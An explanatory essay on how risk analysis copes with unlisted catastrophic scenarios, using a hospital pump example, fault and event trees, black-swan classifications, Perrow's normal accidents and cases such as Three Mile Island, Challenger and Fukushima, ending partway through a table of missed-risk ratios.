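# How risk analysis handles catastrophes that nobody anticipated

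## The question "what could go wrong?" and the list it produces

Risk analysis is the systematic study of the harm that an activity or system might cause. Engineers use it to decide whether a reactor needs another pump, and a regulator may use the same analysis to decide whether the reactor can run. In this field, risk means uncertainty together with possible damage. An heir who doesn't know whether an estate will be worth one million dollars or two is uncertain, but hardly at risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give this example in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The nuclear industry in particular has adopted their definition.

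Risk analysts start by listing what can go wrong, then assess the answers. Each answer is a scenario, meaning a described course of events that leads to harm, and analysts assess it only if somebody has put it on the list. The trouble this can cause is easiest to see in a system so small that its list looks complete.

### A pump and its backup

Suppose a hospital has a basement below the water table, and an electric pump runs all year to keep the groundwater out. If the pump stops, a float switch should start a backup pump, and if the water still rises, an alarm should call a technician. Kaplan and Garrick would ask three questions about this system: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens?

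The main pump can stop. Usually the backup takes over and the hospital pays for a repair. Sometimes the backup does not start, but the alarm sounds and the technician starts the backup by hand after some water has come in. If the backup and the alarm both fail, the basement fills with water overnight.

Suppose the main pump stops in one year out of ten, the backup fails to start one time in ten, and the alarm fails to sound one time in ten. Multiplying along each path gives a yearly likelihood of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the repair, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the shallow flood and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the deep one. Suppose also that the damage is $2,000, $20,000 and $500,000, respectively.

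| Scenario | Probability in a year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump stops, backup takes over | 0.090 | $2,000 | 0.100 |
| Backup does not start, alarm works | 0.009 | $20,000 | 0.010 |
| Backup and alarm both fail | 0.001 | $500,000 | 0.001 |

The first three columns are the whole of Kaplan and Garrick's basic definition. Call a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. Each row is then a triplet, and the risk R is the set of all N of them:

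R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row is a category. "Backup does not start" covers a flat battery, a jammed impeller and many other faults, just as "pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of every size. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice.

Later users have added a fourth question, though not always the same one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a question about the period over which the events might happen, which for the hospital is a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks how confident the analysts are in their first three answers.

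### Why the risk is a curve

The rows of the table are sorted by damage, and the last column adds up their probabilities from the bottom. The hospital has one chance in ten of losing at least $2,000 this year, one in a hundred of losing at least $20,000 and one in a thousand of losing $500,000. Plotted against damage, these probabilities form a staircase that descends to the right. Floods can be any depth, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the steps and call it the risk curve. Its height at the left is the probability of any damage at all, and its right end marks the largest possible damage.

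Many people would reduce all this to one number by multiplying each probability by its consequence. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* still gives that product as the "traditional definition" of risk. Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading, and the hospital example illustrates why. The repair contributes 0.09 × $2,000 = $180 a year, and the shallow flood contributes 0.009 × $20,000, which is also $180. The product rule therefore rates them as the same risk, although the repair is a nuisance that comes up about once in eleven years and the flood is ten times as costly and ten times as rare. Adding the $500 from the deep flood gives an expected loss of $860 a year, the same as for a building with a harmless leak that costs exactly $860 every year.

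Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and that the curve is the risk while its average is only one fact about it. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues on practical grounds in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an expected value is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives the extremes more weight than the average does.

Extreme losses matter most when nobody could recover from them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a risk lies at the far right of the curve, where it makes little sense to average losses over many trials because there would be no second trial.

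A single curve is not enough, because the hospital does not know for certain that its main pump stops in one year out of ten; it might be one in five, or one in twenty. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate frequency (how often something would happen if the same year were repeated many times) from probability (how sure the analyst is about that frequency). They draw a family of curves, each for a different level of confidence. On the 90 percent curve, the analyst is 90 percent confident that damage of a given size or worse happens no more often than the curve shows.

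### Where the rows come from

Analysts have to find the scenarios themselves, because none of this arithmetic produces them. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, called finding them "part science and a large part art". He advised analysts to begin by writing down very clearly what is supposed to happen, the "as-planned" scenario, and to treat everything that can go wrong as a departure from it. Analysts can look for these departures in several ways, all of which require some prior knowledge.

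One way is to work forward. The analyst picks an initiating event, such as the main pump stopping, and asks what could happen at each step after it, such as whether the backup starts and, if it doesn't, whether the alarm works. The resulting drawing is an event tree, and the three rows in the hospital's table are the ends of its branches. To draw it, the analyst has to know which equipment should respond and in what order. The analyst also has to have thought of the initiating event, because a tree that begins with a pump failure will never include a burst water main in the street outside.

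A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the failure, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Here the top event is a deep flood. It happens only if the main pump, the backup and the alarm all fail, so a logic gate marked "and" joins those three. An "or" gate sits below the backup, because a flat battery, a stuck float switch or a closed valve would each be enough to disable it. The method suits people who know which outcome they fear and understand the machinery well enough to trace its causes. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) warns that a tree becomes unmanageable if its top event is too general and gives too narrow a view of the system if the event is too specific. A few trees can be enough if their top events are well chosen. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only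 three, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, and found that these took them through the whole system. But the handbook stresses that a tree is not exhaustive, since it includes only the faults the analyst found most credible.

Analysts can also go through the parts one at a time in a failure mode and effects analysis, listing the ways each can fail and what each failure does to the system. Vesely and colleagues work through an example with two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If the system fails only when both amplifiers do, and they fail independently, the probability of system failure is one in a million. Most amplifier failures leave the circuit open, which the other amplifier can cover, but one in twenty is a short circuit, and a short in either amplifier brings down the system. Another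 one in twenty belongs to 28 miscellaneous modes, which Vesely and colleagues assume are equally serious, to be on the safe side. The estimate rises to two in ten thousand, 200 times the original figure, because the analysis now includes more of the ways an amplifier can fail, even though each amplifier is as reliable as before.

The review depends on having the right parts list and on knowing how the parts fail. It also handles combinations of failures badly. A review of single failures will rate a dead backup pump at the hospital as minor, because it does no harm while the main pump is running, but it becomes critical once the main pump stops. Analysts can make a table of every pair of failures, but Vesely and colleagues consider that feasible only for fairly simple systems.

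Guide words are a more mechanical prompt. In a hazard and operability study, a method common in the chemical industry, a team takes each part of the design and applies words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what the part should do. "Reverse flow" might lead the hospital's team to ask whether water could run back into the basement through the idle pump. The words help only where the team knows how the part should behave, and someone still has to work out what "reverse" would mean in that pipe. Checklists of known hazards save some of that effort, but they contain only hazards that earlier analysts thought of or that came to light in earlier accidents.

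In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant, analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event and a fault tree for each system that should respond to it, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. They combine the trees to estimate how often each sequence would end in damage to the reactor core, then add up these frequencies. In further stages, they model how radioactive material would leave the plant and estimate the harm to people and land.

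The pioneering example was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the NRC later asked an outside group to review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and said that applying it requires adequate data, computing tools, a deep understanding of the plant's engineering and a logical procedure for deciding what to leave out. Leaving things out is unavoidable because a real plant has perhaps billions of possible paths through its logic, so every practical method involves picking out a part small enough to study.

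### Scenarios with no row

Suppose the hospital's two pumps and its alarm all draw their power from one electrical panel, and nobody on the team asked about it. A fault in the panel would flood the basement even if both pumps and the alarm were in working order. If that fault has a probability of 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years, the chance of a $500,000 flood is 0.006 a year, six times the figure in the table, and the expected loss is $3,360 instead of $860. At the other end of the curve, the probability of any damage at all rises only from 0.100 to 0.105. The hospital could therefore compare its table with years of ordinary breakdowns and not notice that the panel fault was missing.

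Any electrician could have foreseen the panel fault, but the analysis counts it only if somebody lists it. The probability of a deep flood is a sum over the rows of the table, so leaving the fault out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, even though nobody examined the panel and judged it safe. Paté-Cornell argues that ignoring a rare but grave event is a serious decision, which people should at least make explicitly. For an unlisted scenario, there was no decision to make explicit. The family of curves doesn't show the omission either if its spread comes only from doubts about the rows in the table.

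Broad categories offer some protection against causes that nobody has identified. If the hospital took its one-in-ten figure for the backup from years of test records, the figure already includes any such cause that stopped the pump during a test. It still excludes the panel fault, because the technician tests the backup with the power on.

Good engineering can make a risk estimate more misleading. Vesely and colleagues imagine a system in which the failures analysts consider have a probability of around one in a thousand, while events just outside the boundary of the study have a probability of around one in ten thousand. Duplicating the equipment lowers the calculated figure to one in a million. The outside events now dominate the risk, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. They had seen calculated failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and less, and wrote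 that such a system will instead fail "at a much higher probability in a way not considered".

Kaplan and Garrick tell of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, the man would have said of course not. Kaplan and Garrick use the story to show that risk is relative to what the observer knows, and the same point applies to their own definition. In 1981 they wrote that the table is the risk if it contains "all the scenarios we can think of". The man's table would have met that standard even though it omitted the snake. In 1997 Kaplan added a small "c", for "complete", after the brackets of the formula to stress that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones.

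An analyst who marks the list with a "c", for complete, still needs grounds for believing that it is. Lewis and colleagues held that event trees and fault trees cannot, even conceptually, be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for a demonstration, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions are small. That standard is sensible, but it requires analysts to judge the size of things that are not on the list. Adding more rows does not settle whether the list is complete either. In a 2000 letter, the NRC's reactor safeguards committee observed that a PRA covers thousands of accident sequences and that completeness was still an issue.

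Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase an unnamed critic of the Reactor Safety Study, who argues that a risk analysis is essentially a list of scenarios. The critic says that the full list is infinite, while any list that people write is finite and therefore incomplete. However careful the work, the critic will not trust the results, because the scenarios that cause worry are "those you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick concede that the point is valid. They reply that every alternative to building reactors would need an analysis with the same gap, and they propose adding a row labelled "other", but neither answer identifies the missing scenarios.

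## Ways a catastrophe can be missing from the list

People call a disaster unanticipated both when nobody had imagined it and when an engineer had warned about it the night before. These failures need different remedies. An unlisted scenario is any sequence of events leading to serious harm that the analysis does not contain, whatever the reason. The hospital with its two pumps can illustrate five of the reasons a scenario might be missing.

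The scenario may be unknown to everyone. Suppose the seals in both pumps slowly dissolve in the local groundwater, through a reaction no chemist has observed. More often, somebody knows about the scenario but the analysts don't. Any electrician, for example, could have pointed out the shared electrical panel. Analysts also leave out scenarios they know about. The hospital may have hired them to study equipment and not river floods, or they may have no way to model what a tired technician does.

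Analysts may also list a scenario and then dismiss it. For example, someone suggests that a water main in the street could burst, someone else estimates that this happens once in 100,000 years, and the row is deleted. Finally, the list may include every fault but omit the combination that does the damage. Suppose a hospital technician switches off the alarm whenever the backup pump is being serviced. The hospital's table is based on the assumption that the two outages are independent, which puts the chance of both being out together at 1 in 100. If the maintenance takes 15 days a year, a deep flood is about five times as likely as the table shows.

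An unlisted scenario that the analysts had not thought of is an unknown risk, even if other people knew about it. An underappreciated risk is one that somebody knew about, or had signs of, but judged too unlikely or too mild to matter. Brainstorming might uncover an unknown risk, but it will do little for an underappreciated one, because someone has already considered and dismissed it.

### Where other classifications draw the lines

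Engineers were separating "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, long before US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrases famous in 2002 (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) similarly divides the risk contributors outside a model into known and unknown ones, and calls the uncertainty they create "completeness uncertainty".

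Contributors to risk that are known to be missing from the model include whole classes of event, such as earthquakes at a plant with no earthquake study, and effects that nobody agrees how to model, such as ageing equipment or a badly run organisation. A plant's owner can extend the model to cover them, narrow the proposed change so that they don't matter, or show that they are too small to affect the decision. A sentence is sometimes enough to show this, as with avalanches at a plant in the desert. Otherwise the owner may calculate the "worst credible outcome" and show that even this would add negligible risk. For unknown contributors, Drouin and colleagues rely on other methods, such as safety margins.

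Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one with a sound technical basis that relevant experts are capable of believing. An owner can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still exclude a real danger if the experts of the day don't believe in it. The guidance also doesn't specify whose knowledge determines whether a contributor is unknown. The analysts didn't know about the hospital's panel fault but could have learned of it by asking the electrician, so it's unclear whether the fault counts as unknown.

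Assumptions can remove scenarios less visibly than a decision about scope. *A conceptual framework* (Aven, 2010) describes a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger in Norway, where analysts assumed that if a passing ship hit a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once. In Aven's simplified event tree for a leak at the plant, an immediate fire exposes nobody, a delayed fire exposes 50 people and an explosion exposes 100, and one in ten of those exposed dies. Every death in the tree comes from gas that ignites late, so an analyst who applied the same assumption to this tree would calculate no deaths.

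Terje Aven proposed the best-known classification by who knew what. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. Aven distinguishes three types because they require different measures: unknown unknowns, unknown knowns (others have the knowledge but "we" do not), and events judged to have a negligible probability.

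| Why the scenario is missing | Drouin and colleagues | Aven |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to everyone | Unknown | Unknown unknown |
| Known to someone, but not to the analysts | Unknown, if only the analysts' knowledge counts | Unknown known |
| Left out of scope or impossible to model | Known, but not in the model | No clear place |
| Dismissed as negligible | Known, but not in the model | Judged negligible |
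| Listed faults that nobody combined | No separate class | No separate type |

Neither scheme has a separate row for combinations, but the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a main contributor, calls them an important form of black swan. Its example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. Any analyst of offshore drilling would list a blowout. In this blowout, the crew misread a pressure test and missed signs that fluid was entering the well, the diverter could not carry the gas away, and the shear ram failed to seal the well. The association doubts that anybody considered that sequence relevant beforehand, and adds that analysts who did spot such a combination would normally ignore it as too improbable.

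Nassim Taleb, the former trader who popularised the term, defines it differently in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*. He requires that nothing in the past convincingly points to the event's possibility, that its impact is extreme and that people afterwards make up explanations that make it look predictable. A Black Swan in this sense can be a good event, such as a scientific discovery. The first condition would exclude many events that Aven includes as "judged negligible", because they had precedents. In his *Glossary*, Taleb calls events that people can partly take into account, such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, "Gray Swans", but the line is not firm, since he counts the crash of 1987 as a Black Swan in the prologue.

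Aven and Taleb agree that surprise depends on the observer. Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake in reading his work, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Surprise also depends on the scale considered. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association observes that a realistic analysis might lead the oil industry to expect a major accident somewhere within ten years, but the accident would still surprise the crew of the platform where it happened.

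Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, want to reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns and consider Aven's wider use counterproductive for managing risk. They have a point, because a company that ignored a warning can call the result a black swan and sound blameless. But Aven's distinctions are still useful under other names, and it is hard for an event to qualify as "unknown to everyone".

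### Three Mile Island and the case for unlistable accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should, but it stuck open when it should have closed seconds later. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Two other valves, which somebody had left closed, blocked the emergency feedwater for eight minutes. The reactor was losing water through the stuck valve, but the gauge that the operators relied on showed a rising level. Fearing that the system was too full, they cut back the pumps that were replacing the water, and about half of the core melted.

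The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the Three Mile Island accident for the president's commission. He then argued in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that better training and equipment would not prevent others like it. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate that followed, quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

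Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises Perrow's argument that something is always failing in a large plant. In his account, each of the failures at Three Mile Island was trivial by itself and had a backup, but the way they interacted made them dangerous.

Perrow's next premise is that some systems have what he calls interactive complexity, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not be able to see. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes it as a condition where no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. Analysts can't simply work through the possibilities, because a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

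He then adds tight coupling, which means the system has no slack, so a disturbance in one part spreads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had only minutes to respond. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so two departments that confuse each other can sort it out the following week.

Perrow concludes that if a system has both properties, some unforeseen combination of small failures will eventually defeat its safeguards, however good the management. He calls this a normal accident, or a system accident, where "normal" means inevitable rather than frequent. *Book Review*, a discussion of his 1984 book, quotes his comparison with death, which is normal although "we only do it once". More safeguards may not help, because they add parts and therefore interactions. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that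 typical precautions can create new categories of accident; at Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

This would mean that no amount of diligence can complete a list of scenarios. The argument is persuasive about combinations, but it doesn't establish any particular level of danger. Its conclusion that some accident will happen is true both of a system certain to fail once in a million years and of one that fails every decade. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation example, objects that complexity and coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. Something still has to go wrong, and how often it does depends partly on maintenance and training.

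Three Mile Island is also an imperfect example of an unanticipated accident. The president's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, found that almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too the relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the injection pumps, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and was not damaged. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been possible and perhaps probable at full power. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

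Before the Davis-Besse incident, perhaps nobody had thought of this combination of events. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, someone knew about it, but the people in the control room did not. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) therefore attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information, and denies that it was a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The evidence favours Hopkins's explanation of this accident, but it does not show whether other plants contain combinations that nobody has encountered yet.

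High-reliability researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, spent time with aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and the staff of a nuclear plant. Perrow had argued that such organisations face a contradiction, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement while tight coupling requires central control. The researchers found that carrier crews managed both. The crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but under pressure authority moved to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing.

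Karl Weick and colleagues later condensed such findings into five habits, which the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association now recommends to its industry. People in organisations with these habits worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch the work itself closely, prepare to recover from surprises and let whoever knows most about a problem decide. None of these habits requires a complete list of what could go wrong. A crew that treats every small oddity as a possible warning may stop a combination of failures halfway, without having predicted it. But aircraft carrier crews land planes thousands of times a year and so have many small failures to learn from, while an organisation that guards against a single enormous failure has much less practice.

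The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories on such an organisation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). US nuclear forces got through the Cold War without an accidental detonation or an accidental war, which seemed to support the high-reliability view. Sagan derived opposing predictions about redundancy, discipline and learning from the theories, then searched the archives for close calls. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the US base at Thule in Greenland. It was circling there so that if contact with the base's missile-warning radar was lost, the crew could report whether the radar had been attacked. If the bomber had hit the radar station, the warning system and its backup would have gone silent together, as they might in a Soviet attack. The planners who added the bomber to prevent a false alarm had not considered that it could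 cause one.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and that organisations often learned the wrong lessons because admitting a close call was embarrassing. La Porte answered that the high-reliability group had never promised freedom from accidents and did not see the theories as rivals. The close calls show that even a highly disciplined organisation missed combinations that its own safeguards had created, but they do not settle the debate, because the safeguards also held each time.

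*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, from a systems-safety group at MIT, criticises both theories and proposes that engineers analyse safety as a property of the whole system. *High reliability organizations* notes that Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in systems safety, addresses the same features as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can manage them.

### Four more accidents, and who knew

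On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, so the lithium-7 supplied extra fusion fuel and neutrons. Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995) quotes Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, saying that the designers had missed the reaction entirely.

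Of the five accidents, this comes closest to a scenario unknown to everyone. But the designers knew that the lithium-7 was there. They were wrong about it, and better measurements could have corrected them. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association describes a similar case. Until about 1960, experts accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, because experiments that used too little gas had seemed to show this.

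The size of the Castle Bravo explosion was an unknown risk, but the commanders had considered the risk of fallout on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and thought it small enough to accept. A later account by the Defense Nuclear Agency records that, the night before the test, they learned that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing towards Rongelap. They went ahead without evacuating the atoll. Fallout sickened islanders there and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

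The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission led by William Rogers found that in 1982 NASA had listed the joint among the items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo of a catastrophe that would cost lives. On the evening before the launch, with near-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

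*Challenger* therefore belongs mainly with scenarios that people listed and dismissed, although the top officials were also unaware of a scenario that others knew about. It is a strong counterexample to Taleb's claim that people would have prevented the attacks of September 2001 if the attacks had been reasonably conceivable the day before. Thiokol's engineers argued for hours about the temperature at which the O-rings might fail, but the shuttle still flew.

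NASA repeated the pattern with *Columbia*. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered through the damage on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures, even though the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. Because shuttles had returned safely after earlier foam losses, managers saw foam as a repair problem between flights. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit but got none.

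Many at NASA did not believe that light foam could break the hard panels on the front edge of the wing. The board's investigators fired a piece of foam at one of these panels at about 530 miles (850 km) an hour, and it left a hole roughly 40 centimetres across. The scenario was again known and dismissed, but *Columbia* resembles Castle Bravo in that the dismissal rested on a physical belief that nobody had properly tested.

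At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for waves of about 6 metres, but the tsunami was more than twice as high. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all power. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Executives doubted the assessment and asked an engineering society to study the method further, so the plant had no new sea wall when the tsunami came.

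The tsunami that struck Fukushima was an underappreciated risk, and the accident unfolded partly in ways that fell outside the usual scope of risk assessments. Siu (2020), in *PRA and Risk‐Informed Decision Making at the NRC*, recalls that typical American assessments around 2011 studied a single reactor running at power, and that analysts sometimes dismissed external floods. At Fukushima, several reactors and fuel pools were in trouble at once, and radiation and explosions from some hampered work elsewhere on the site. There was a precedent in France in December 1999, when a storm drove water over and around the dike at the Blayais plant, through an internal fire door and into rooms with safety equipment, disabling some of the emergency pumps at two reactors.

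In four of the five accidents, somebody had described the central danger in writing beforehand, and even for Castle Bravo, somebody had described the danger of fallout. This doesn't show that four out of five catastrophes are known in advance, because these accidents were famous and led to large inquiries, which are good at finding old memos.

### Foreseen, foreseeable and obvious afterwards

Knowing how an event turned out makes that outcome seem more predictable. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975) tested this with short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the description and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Others did the same after reading a version that stated one of the outcomes as fact. On average, one group that read only the description gave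 a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while students told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. The first group gave a Gurkha victory a 21.3 percent chance, while students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4 percent.

Readers who were told an outcome judged it more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds they gave it roughly doubled. The effect tended to be stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which makes it a particular problem when judging catastrophes. Readers who believed the British had won also gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

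Accident investigators are in much the same position as those students. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Documents written before the accident give some protection against hindsight, because nobody can rewrite Boisjoly's memo or TEPCO's calculation afterwards. The problem remains, though, because investigators look for warnings about the thing that failed and have little reason to count warnings about things that didn't. The *Columbia* board noted that the shuttle programme listed 4,222 items whose failure could mean losing the vehicle and crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Even a manager who knew that one of these items would cause the next disaster would not have known which one.

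A scenario was foreseen if somebody described it beforehand, and foreseeable if somebody could have described it with the knowledge of the time and a reasonable effort. Records can establish whether a scenario was foreseen, but whether it was foreseeable depends on what one considers reasonable. The Davis-Besse memo shows that somebody foresaw the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody seems to have foreseen the yield of Castle Bravo, but it was arguably foreseeable, since physicists could have studied lithium-7 more closely. Even "foreseen" can be ambiguous when analysts identified an event but judged it negligible. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association says that they foresaw such an event in the sense that they predicted it could happen, but not in the sense that they considered it probable.

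Thekdi and Aven (2023) write in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* that many events labelled unforeseeable seem, in hindsight, to have been foreseeable. That may well be right, but these events would seem foreseeable in hindsight whether or not they were, so the claim needs support from records made before the events.

Even good records may not settle whether a catastrophe could have been foreseen. Japanese courts reached different conclusions about the Fukushima tsunami, although all of them had the calculation of 15.7 metres in evidence. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to protect the plant against a tsunami that the court held they could have foreseen. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, finding that they could not have predicted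 a tsunami of that size. Later that year, the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2022 judgment.

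## How much lists have left out, and how little people notice

Showing how much of a system's risk analysts usually miss takes more than a few famous accidents. Someone has to estimate both the system's total risk and the risk from causes the analysts knew about and took seriously. The ratio of the total to the known part is 1 if the analysts missed nothing that mattered, and 5 if they missed four-fifths of the risk. For a deep flood in the hospital basement, the ratio was 6 because of the shared electrical panel.

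The total becomes apparent only later, after accidents have exposed some of what was missing. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) used some 60 years of records from spacecraft, reactors and other machines to estimate such ratios. Their ratios combine unknown and underappreciated risks.

### Shuttles and rockets

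For the space shuttle, they built on a NASA study, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011). It applied a late risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to earlier launches, using the shuttle's design at the time of each launch. It estimated that the crew of the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of dying.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked what a detailed analysis would have found without the lessons of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. They replaced the model's early figures for booster failure and for debris strikes during ascent with the much lower figures from the end of the programme. This cut the estimated risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The total risk was about five times the known risk just before the 25th flight, which was *Challenger*'s last, and about three times the known risk before the 87th.

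The "known risk" here is a reconstruction, and analysts' actual forecasts varied much more. One put the risk of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 35. Compared with 1 in 12, the first forecast was too low by a factor of roughly 80 to 800, and the second by a factor of three. A careful team might therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of 5, and some real teams underestimated it by far more.

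The total is also an estimate, and the early flights are only a weak test of it. If every flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing the crew, the shuttle had about a 1 in 8 chance of flying 24 times without a disaster, as it did before *Challenger* was lost. That record is a little surprising, so the early total may be somewhat high.

The ratio also depends on which accidents happened, because Benjamin and colleagues count as missing only what the two disasters revealed. With better luck on both flights, the same hardware would have had a ratio close to 1, and any danger that never became apparent in 30 years is absent from both figures. The ratio also doesn't measure a lack of imagination, at least for the shuttle, since Benjamin and colleagues class both disasters as underappreciated.

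Other rockets have failed often enough for a more direct comparison. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, about one in eleven. Benjamin and colleagues plotted failure rates against flight number for several rocket families. Where the rate dropped steeply over the early flights and then levelled off, they attributed the steep part of the curve to causes that engineers had not known about or had underrated.

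They put the ratio at about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, whose engineers worked under extreme time pressure, about 3 for the American Atlas, where the pressure was somewhat less, and about 1 for the American Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and those failures had already exposed most of what an analysis of Delta would have missed.

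The attribution may be wrong. The calculation for these rockets uses no old risk analyses, and failures could also have dropped steeply early on because crews and factories got better at avoiding faults everybody knew about.

Benjamin and colleagues had to assume how much of the improvement in ordinary hardware came from finding hidden causes. Hydro-mechanical devices with a new design failed up to 12 times as often as those with a mature design, and US Army systems such as helicopters, missiles and ground radar up to six times as often. They assume that better technology accounts for a factor of two in each case, which leaves ratios of about 6 and 3 for finding hidden causes. If technology accounted for a factor of four, those ratios would be 3 and 1.5.

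| System | Total risk as a multiple of known risk | Share of the total that analysts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 | 90% |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | about 6 | 83% |
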